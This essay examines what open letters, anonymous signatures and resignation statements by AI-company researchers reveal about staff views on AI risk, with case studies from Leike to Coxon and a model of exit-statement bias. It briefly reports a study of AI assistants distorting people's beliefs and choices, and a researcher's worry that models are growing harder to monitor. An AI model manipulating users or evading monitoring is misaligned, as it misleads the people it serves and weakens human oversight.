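In June 2024, weeks after Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and asked the companies for four commitments:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
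2. Set up a process for raising concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. Let current and former employees raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

| Signers of the Right to Warn letter | Named | Anonymous |
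|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI employees | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI employees | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |

OpenAI responded politely, saying it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and already had an anonymous hotline. But it did not endorse the letter, though it later endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter withheld their names, compared with only 18 percent of OpenAI's signers on the launch-day list in 2026. If each of the four had also had an 18 percent chance of withholding their name, the chance that all four would do so was about one in 1,000.

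That calculation assumes that the four decided separately, but they may well have decided together. The obvious explanation is still that a letter demanding protection from one's employer is riskier to sign than one the employer supports.

The Right to Warn signatures are strong evidence of what the 13 signers believed, because signing brought them few rewards and some risk, but they are almost no evidence of what the rest of OpenAI's staff believed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the only current employee to sign by name, also signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

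### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, of using its safety reputation to try to attract investors and staff, of quietly weakening its safety pledges and of lobbying for regulation that serves its interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signers by November 24.

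None of the 92 people on the launch-day list gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta as their current employer. The list included Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI researcher, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another company. Some of the 900 or more people who signed later may work at those four companies. No current employee appears to have explained publicly why they didn't sign.

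There are several possible reasons. The form required a full name and had no anonymous option. An Anthropic employee who signed would have been calling her employer reckless just as it went public, and an OpenAI employee might have seemed to be attacking a competitor. Many Anthropic employees presumably also disagree with the statement. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson defends the company's approach as an attempt to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Some people join Anthropic because they believe this.

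The statement also combines several accusations, and someone who accepts all but one of them can't honestly sign. Evan Hubinger, for example, has said publicly that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he could still think it unfair to accuse the company of a "reckless attempt to amass power".

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". If he is right, some of those researchers may work at Anthropic's competitors or even at Anthropic, and they might have signed if they could do so anonymously. Ten anonymous signatures from confirmed Anthropic employees would have been better evidence of opinion inside the company than hundreds from professors.

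A signature also doesn't show that the signer fears AI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside the heads of two groups that campaign for a pause. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Both camps can accept the phrase "self-serving regulation". Someone like Verdon can take it to mean that Anthropic wants too many rules, whereas the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

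### Anonymous signatures as data

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the public signature list posted on the code-sharing site GitHub on launch day, counted 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. So 76 percent gave a name. The list shows an employer next to each anonymous signature, which makes it possible to compare companies.

| Company | Signers | Anonymous | Share anonymous | Company's public response |
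|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | Endorsed the letter |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | Endorsed the letter |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% | No immediate reply to CNN |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | Declined to comment |

Google's signers were the most likely to withhold their names, and by Trask's count its AI staff were less likely to sign than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Both differences could be because signing felt riskier at a company that had not endorsed the letter. Meta had not endorsed it either, yet its signers were about as willing to be named as OpenAI's. But only 62 Meta employees signed, and they may have been the ones least worried about speaking up.

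Anthropic is the more puzzling case, because 128 of its employees signed anonymously even though their chief executive had signed the same letter by name. Most of them probably had reasons other than fear of Anthropic, perhaps to avoid online abuse or to keep their politics from future employers. A larger share of staff also signed at Anthropic than at the other companies, so its signers may have included more hesitant people.

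Named and anonymous signatures provide different evidence of what signers believe. Someone who signs by name accepts a risk, but may also be trying to impress colleagues. An anonymous signer can't impress anybody, so conformity is a less likely motive. But signing anonymously carries almost no risk, so someone who doubts the text might still sign to raise the total.

Its value also depends on what the organizers checked. A well-known OpenAI employee who writes online as "roon" is listed under that name. He said that he signed with his real name and the organizers preferred the pseudonym, so they knew who he was. If they also confirmed where each anonymous signer worked, those signatures may be confidential rather than anonymous. If they didn't, an outsider could have posed as an employee. Anyone using the counts should first ask the organizers whether they confirmed employment. *The MisAnthropic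 Statement* uses a confirmation email, which shows that a signer controls an email address but doesn't confirm the signer's identity.

Organizers could test whether people hide their names more often when a claim is riskier by offering the same employees three statements at once: that the world may need the option to slow AI development, that it should slow down now, and that their own employer is acting recklessly. Employees could sign each statement by name, sign it anonymously or not sign it. Suppose 100 people at a company sign the first statement, 20 of them anonymously, and 30 sign the third, 24 of them anonymously. The anonymous share would be 20 percent for the first and 80 percent for the third, and only six of the 30 critics would have appeared on a letter that required names. Organizers could also privately ask anonymous signers whether they were more worried about their employer,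 the public or future jobs.

The signatures don't show what non-signers think. About 97 percent of OpenAI's staff had not signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the evening it came out, but that doesn't mean they all opposed it. Mowshowitz thought the organizers had concentrated on senior people, so many others may never have received an invitation. A surveyor could ask a random sample of non-signers whether they had seen the letter before it was published and whether they agreed with it.

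### Letters that show people they are not alone

Organizers of open letters usually want to change opinion rather than measure it. The Center for AI Safety wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of AI. It intended its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from 2023 to make this easier and to create common knowledge of how many experts shared those concerns. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

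A public letter is a remedy for pluralistic ignorance. If two engineers at competing companies both sign one, each learns the other's view and knows the other has learned theirs, so either can raise the subject without fear of seeming odd. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* to create common knowledge. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies saw that the rest "also think we need to slow this down".

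The signers agreed only that the world may need the option to slow down, and some of them, like Hadfield, did not think a slowdown was needed yet. A vague letter can replace one mistake about what colleagues think with another by making a group look more alarmed than it is. It can also make a group look calmer than it is, because more worried people, like Carroll, signed the same mild text.

People who want to create common knowledge have a reason to sign a text they only half agree with. David Clyde of OpenAI, who feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown, wrote that "demonstrating broad agreement on this statement seems a valuable step". He evidently believed what he signed, but someone with more doubts could have signed for the same reason.

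*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes critics who say that warnings about AI are part of a paid campaign to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston replies that much of this criticism comes from industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons to oppose regulation. He has also criticized Anthropic, as a signatory of *The MisAnthropic Statement*.

The skeptics would say of *Pacing the Frontier* that companies in the lead benefit if everybody slows down, because their competitors can't catch up. That could help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter so quickly, but it fits less well with some of the other supporters. Allwork.Space (2026) named the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards as one of them, and its co-founder Adler is the person who relayed the damning opinion of Anthropic. The chief scientists of Meta and Thinking Machines also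 signed, though neither company makes the most capable models.

Some signers shared the skeptics' worry. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands, but that he was signing because a mechanism invented during a crisis would surely be bad. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "a bit conflicted" because he firmly opposed regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. A reader who saw only their names would have missed these reservations.

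## What researchers say after they leave

Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. In September he resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. He may have believed this in July without saying so, or he may have changed his mind over the summer. People who quote exit statements as proof of what staff secretly believe tend to assume that those who left held these views all along.

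A critical statement by a former employee can have one of four origins:

- **A hidden view.** She held it while she worked there and told nobody who could act on it.
- **An internal view.** She told managers or colleagues, but not the public.
- **A new view.** She formed it because of the events that made her leave.
- **An audience view.** Her new employer, donors or readers have shaped what she says.

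If a researcher hid her view before she left, her answers to a survey at the time might have been false. If she shared it only with colleagues, it might have been missing from anything she said publicly. If she formed the view later, her earlier answers could have been candid even if they were the opposite of what she says now. If she is adapting what she says to a new audience, her current statements are weak evidence of what she believed before.

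Researchers who leave can't always tell which of these applies to them. In 1982, the political scientist Gregory Markus asked Americans to recall political attitudes they had reported to interviewers in 1973. Their recollections were closer to their 1982 attitudes than to what they had said in 1973. A researcher who leaves a company angry may likewise remember having had doubts from the start. What she said before leaving is therefore better evidence of her earlier views than her later memory of them.

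### Three departures from OpenAI in 2024

While Jan Leike worked at OpenAI, he was open about the danger of AI, but the public did not know that he was arguing with his bosses. In July 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever announced their new team on OpenAI's website, where they wrote that superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction and that nobody yet knew how to control it. After resigning in May 2024, Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

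By his own account, Leike already held this critical view while he worked at OpenAI. Sam Altman's reply fits that account. He agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after his post, and Anthropic benefits when people think OpenAI is careless. But Leike had described a long dispute with people who could have denied it, and Altman did not deny it.

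William Saunders, who worked on the same team, left in February 2024. That July he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that during his three years at OpenAI he had sometimes wondered whether the company was more like the Apollo program or the Titanic. In September he told a US Senate subcommittee that he resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about human-level AI on its own.

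The Titanic remark comes closest of these statements to revealing a hidden view, since Saunders described a question he had asked himself. But he had faith before he lost it, so if he had been surveyed in his first year, he might have given a hopeful answer and meant it. His relative quiet in the months after he left is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI's exit agreement banned criticism until late May. In June he signed the Right to Warn letter by name.

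Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for human-level AI, left in October 2024 and explained why on his blog. He wrote that so many people now reviewed what OpenAI put out that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He thought it reasonable for companies to limit publishing somewhat and had helped write OpenAI's limits, but they had become too much for him. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for human-level AI, a view he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to find controversial.

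Brundage was therefore describing a limit on what staff could publish, not revealing a secret disagreement about the danger. His account is more credible because he was otherwise friendly to the company and accepted that some limits were needed. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry and was grateful for his work. But the limit he described applied to papers, and he did not say whether anyone would have stopped him from answering an anonymous survey.

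He was harsher in March 2025, when he accused OpenAI of rewriting history in a new document about its approach to safety. In his view, the document misrepresented the cautious release of the early language model GPT-2, which he had worked on. OpenAI published the document months after he left, so he can't have been hiding this criticism while he worked there. Anyone who collects quotations from former employees should check when the criticized event happened as well as when the employee left.

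### Unwelcome findings and advertisements

Wired reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left as the company became more reluctant to publish findings about the harm AI might do to the economy. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had told colleagues in a parting message that the team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and serving as the company's advocacy arm. Outsiders learned of the message only because somebody told a reporter. Much of the rest of the story came from people Wired did not name.

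Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a message to staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but also had to build solutions, because it was bringing the technology into the world and was not only a research institution. He was defending a change of emphasis more than denying one. A spokesperson said the team's work was rigorous and that OpenAI had expanded it.

If Wired's sources are right, the case also shows that researchers can answer a survey candidly and still be wrong because a company withheld its findings. No survey design can fix this. Suppose a company runs ten studies, four of which find large job losses, and publishes only the other six. An economist elsewhere who reads those six may candidly report that job losses look unlikely, but her answer will be too optimistic because she hasn't seen the other four.

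Zoë Hitzig, another researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026, on the day the company began testing ads in ChatGPT. In an essay for the New York Times, she wrote that the week had confirmed her "slow realization" that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. She feared that the ads would give the company a reason to exploit what people confide to a chatbot, though she did not think advertising was wrong in itself. OpenAI says in its published rules that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot see conversations.

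Hitzig's statement mostly reflects a new view, because an event with a known date prompted it, though a slow realization must have begun earlier. It also had little to do with human extinction. She and Cunningham both co-wrote OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, so they probably shouldn't count as two independent witnesses.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, posted his farewell letter to colleagues on X. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, at Anthropic and in society. He gave no example of Anthropic failing to do so, and he said he was proud of his work on transparency inside the company.

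paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counts the resignations of Leike, Sharma and Coxon as the "same genre, same warning". That is unfair to Sharma's letter, which is much vaguer than Leike's posts and less specific about AI. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his research, and noted that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards. One of his worries was certainly not hidden, because weeks earlier he and his colleagues had published a study of how AI assistants can distort people's beliefs and choices. His remark about values could be an internal view or a new one, and the letter doesn't settle which.

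None of these departures is a clear case of a hidden view. Such cases may be rare, or they may just be hard to document. A manager can confirm that a researcher argued with him, but a doubt she kept private leaves no record unless she wrote it in a diary or a private message.

### Coxon's thread

Coxon was 27 and had spent about three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) calls him a safety researcher, but he helped make models more capable. So his resignation is evidence about safety researchers mainly because of what he reported hearing from colleagues and how some of them responded.

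On September 8, 2026, he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. In his view, OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no competitor would act as responsibly. He said the fear was not a marketing stunt and that, if anything, senior people toned it down for the press. He thought the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

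The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race, but did not call it fake. He told Axios the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried about what it would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead.

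He said he finally quit because of that pressure and because models were becoming harder to monitor. So he seems to have left at least partly because his views had changed. Others inside the companies shared the underlying worry. He told ABC News that people in every part of the company talked about the big risks perhaps a couple of times a week, and more often in recent months. If that is accurate, Anthropic's staff were not afraid to discuss the danger with each other.

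Skeptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. paddo considers this an ordinary press embargo, which it probably was. Still, the advance interview seems somewhat at odds with Coxon's statement to ABC News that he had not been hoping for any big response. Giving a national newspaper an interview in advance shows that he wanted some readers, but he could want them and still be sincere.

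### The people who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon's post about fear inside the companies less than an hour and a half later, according to the timestamps on the posts Zeteo reproduced. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this above 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

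Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote a thread in a personal capacity. He said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that senior staff tend to worry more than junior staff. In his account, commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors push the companies to carry on anyway. He also wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align their systems, only methods that nudge them toward better behavior.

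Anna Wang, also at Anthropic and previously at Google DeepMind, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone, and said that preventing this had been "literally my day job".

The replies support some of Coxon's claims much better than others.

| Coxon's claim | What people still at the companies wrote |
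|---|---|
| The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Hubinger and Wang agreed. Hubinger's figure covers a longer period, to about 2036. |
| Senior people sound calmer in the press than in private | Marks wrote that concern rises with seniority, but did not compare anyone's public and private remarks. |
| Anthropic understands the danger and races anyway | Marks gave much the same explanation for why companies keep building. |
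| OpenAI's staff have not taken in what is at stake | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the time called for "extreme caution", which counts slightly against the claim. |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best. |

The claim about the press matters most for candor, and the evidence for it is indirect. Coxon named no executive, so nobody can compare private remarks with public ones. Some executives had already been fairly blunt. Dario Amodei, for example, said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". That figure is higher than Hubinger's lower bound, but the wording is vague enough that a listener could take it to mean mass unemployment.

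Marks's remark about seniority is the most useful new evidence, because journalists mostly interview senior people. If they are the most worried, a calm interview is more likely to understate their worry. But senior people may have been more worried when they joined, rather than becoming so as they learned more. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to build a more careful company and presumably hired people who shared their concerns. Many of those early employees would be senior by now. People hired later to sell software may be calmer because they joined for other reasons.

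When Hubinger writes "we" and Wang writes "my peers", they are also estimating what other people think. AE Studio's 2024 survey found that alignment researchers overestimated how alarmed their colleagues were, so Hubinger's estimate of his own worry is more reliable than his impression of everyone else's.

### The companies' answers

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic later told CBS it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, according to paddo.

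Amodei responded within the week with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, which called for companies to slow down together. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He went further in the interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. That accusation is harsher than Coxon's, since softening a statement isn't lying. It is also convenient for Amodei, whose company presents itself as the industry's honest exception.

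Amodei and Coxon disagreed more about what to do. Amodei writes in the essay that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress, whereas Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models' abilities. paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", but Coxon told ABC News that the essay was a substantial step toward the slowdown he wanted.

### Could staff speak or not?

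At least some employees of AI companies can speak about extinction. Hubinger replied the same evening under his own name, and Marks, Wang and others followed within a day. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, took a public position on Coxon and sided with them.

Hubinger, too, had already made the main point of his September reply to Coxon, that nobody has solved the alignment problem, in public ten months earlier. In November 2025 he published an essay on LessWrong called *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document he had written for colleagues at Anthropic. The September reply differed mainly in reaching a larger audience, though The Next Web wrote that it was the first time someone senior had put the honest version of Anthropic's record in his own words.

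Mowshowitz called the replies a preference cascade, the kind of chain reaction that Kuran saw in the 1989 revolutions. This may fit some of the people who had said nothing before, such as those who added that they were writing in a personal capacity, but it doesn't fit Hubinger well. To find out whether the thread released hidden views, a reader would have to look up what each person had written before September 8, and would probably find that several had been saying similar things for years to far fewer people.

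A narrower version of the complaint has better support. The employees who agreed with Coxon did so about the danger and the lack of a solution. None of the Anthropic replies that the press quoted most widely endorsed his accusation that the company was acting irresponsibly. Coxon himself made that accusation only on the day he resigned. While still employed, he had signed the much milder July letter.

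Staff may have avoided the accusation because they feared the consequences or because they disagreed with it. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic is trying its best suggests that he, at least, disagreed. People who think their employer is reckless also tend to leave, so those who remain to be quoted are more likely to approve of it. The Next Web observes that the two men appear to share a view of the risk but differ over whether beating a less careful competitor is a good enough reason to keep working at Anthropic.

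The episode is a poor guide to other companies because Anthropic's leaders often talk about catastrophe, and an employee who does the same is following their example. Two members of OpenAI's safety staff also wrote, in a personal capacity, that the companies should slow down. News broke a month later that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, for reasons it never fully explained, which may have made their colleagues more careful.

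The episode is one more reason for surveyors to separate questions about extinction from questions about the employer, since Anthropic employees were evidently able to talk about extinction under their own names.

### Why leavers can't measure opinion inside

Even a large and honest collection of exit statements would give a misleading picture of the people who stay. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 20 percent of whom are critical of its approach to safety, and that 15 percent of the critics leave in a year, compared with 8 percent of the others. Half of the departing critics speak out, but only 5 percent of the other leavers do, because someone who leaves for a reason like a shorter commute has little to say publicly.

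| | Critics | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Employees at the start | 200 | 800 |
| Leave during the year | 30 | 64 |
| Leave and speak out | 15 | about 3 |

The public hears roughly 18 exit statements, 15 of them critical. A newspaper could accurately report that more than four in five of the former employees who spoke out criticized the company, even though four in five of its employees had no such complaint.

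Most of the distortion comes from critics being more likely to speak out after leaving, rather than more likely to leave. If critics left at the same rate as everybody else but were still ten times as likely to speak out, 71 percent of the statements would be critical. If critics left more often but all leavers were equally likely to speak, 32 percent would be critical. A survey answered by all 94 leavers would also find 32 percent critical, so even that would overstate how common criticism is inside the organization.

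The share of exit statements that are critical changes little with the share of employees who are critics, unless critics are rare. At the same rates of leaving and speaking, half the statements would be critical at a company where 5 percent of employees are critics. That share would be 93 percent if 40 percent were critics, and 97 percent if 60 percent were. Someone who sees that nearly all exit statements are negative therefore can't tell whether critics are a large minority of the company or a clear majority.

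A nondisparagement agreement can skew the result the other way. If it silences nine out of ten of the departing critics who would otherwise have spoken, only one or two critical statements remain, and the critical share falls from 82 percent to about 32 percent, even though nothing has changed inside the company. Comparing the exit statements of two companies, or of one company before and after it changes its exit paperwork, can therefore be as misleading as taking a single total at face value.

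In the example, the public also hears from only 15 of the 200 critics. Another 170 have not left, and 15 left without speaking publicly. The 15 who spoke may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to safety, such as having savings or a large online following.

Some statements get far more attention than others. By paddo's count, Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, while Leike's resignation had about 6 million and Sharma's 1 million. A reader who judges opinion at Anthropic by what she remembers seeing will in effect be judging it by one man, who says he had worked there for four months.

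A surveyor who wants to learn from former staff should list everyone who left in a given period, including those who said nothing publicly, and ask them all the same questions she asks current staff. She would find most of the names on LinkedIn. She should report the two groups separately, because combining them would make current staff look more critical than they are.

### A test for exit statements

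Exit statements remain useful as evidence of what one person saw and thought. Four checks help to show how much a particular statement reveals about views held before leaving:

1. **Find something dated that the person said earlier.** Leike's 2023 announcement shows that he was worried about extinction while at OpenAI, and Hubinger's 2025 essay shows the same for someone who never left. Coxon's signature from July shows that he already wanted a way to slow down. It doesn't show that he already thought Anthropic irresponsible. Private messages and internal documents count too, if someone else can confirm their dates. When nothing earlier exists, treat the view as possibly new.

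2. **See whether people who still work there confirm the same claim.** They have more to lose and no departure to justify. But agreement on one point doesn't carry over to the others. Hubinger confirmed the fear of extinction, and headlines that then presented him as endorsing all of Coxon's criticisms went too far. Check also that the witnesses are independent and not friends from one team.

3. **Add up what the person gave up and gained.** Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares but told Axios that he still owned equity in OpenAI. If warnings about powerful AI really do work as advertising, he stood to gain a little from his own, and if they scare investors away, he stood to lose. A new employer, book or campaign belongs in the sum as well. Coxon said he was leaving the industry, which removes the most obvious motive to please a competitor.

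4. **Look for leavers who say they had no hidden disagreement.** They rarely make the news, and leaving them out guarantees a gloomy result.

The third check may soon become more important. Coxon was due to testify alongside company representatives at a New York City Council hearing on October 5. Turner was also expected, as was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) describes a proposal before the council that would pay whistleblowers who report violations a share of the fines collected from AI companies. The payments could encourage people to speak up who now keep quiet because they can't afford to lose their jobs. They would also give critics of the companies a new reason to doubt what former employees say. Since the payments would come from fines, they would reward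 evidence of a violation rather than a frightening risk estimate.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is the best example for the fourth check. He took over much of its alignment work after Leike left, and in August 2024 he also left for Anthropic. Schulman wrote that he was not leaving because of any lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI, and that its leaders had been very committed to investing in it. Within three months, he and Leike had both gone from leading alignment work at OpenAI to joining the same competitor, and had given opposite accounts of how well OpenAI supported that work.

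Schulman may have given the more favorable account because he wanted to stay on good terms with old friends, and he had an interest in the reputation of a company he had helped found. Leike had just lost a long argument, which may have made him more critical. Or both men may have been candid. OpenAI may have treated alignment research better after Leike's public criticism, or the two may have expected different things.
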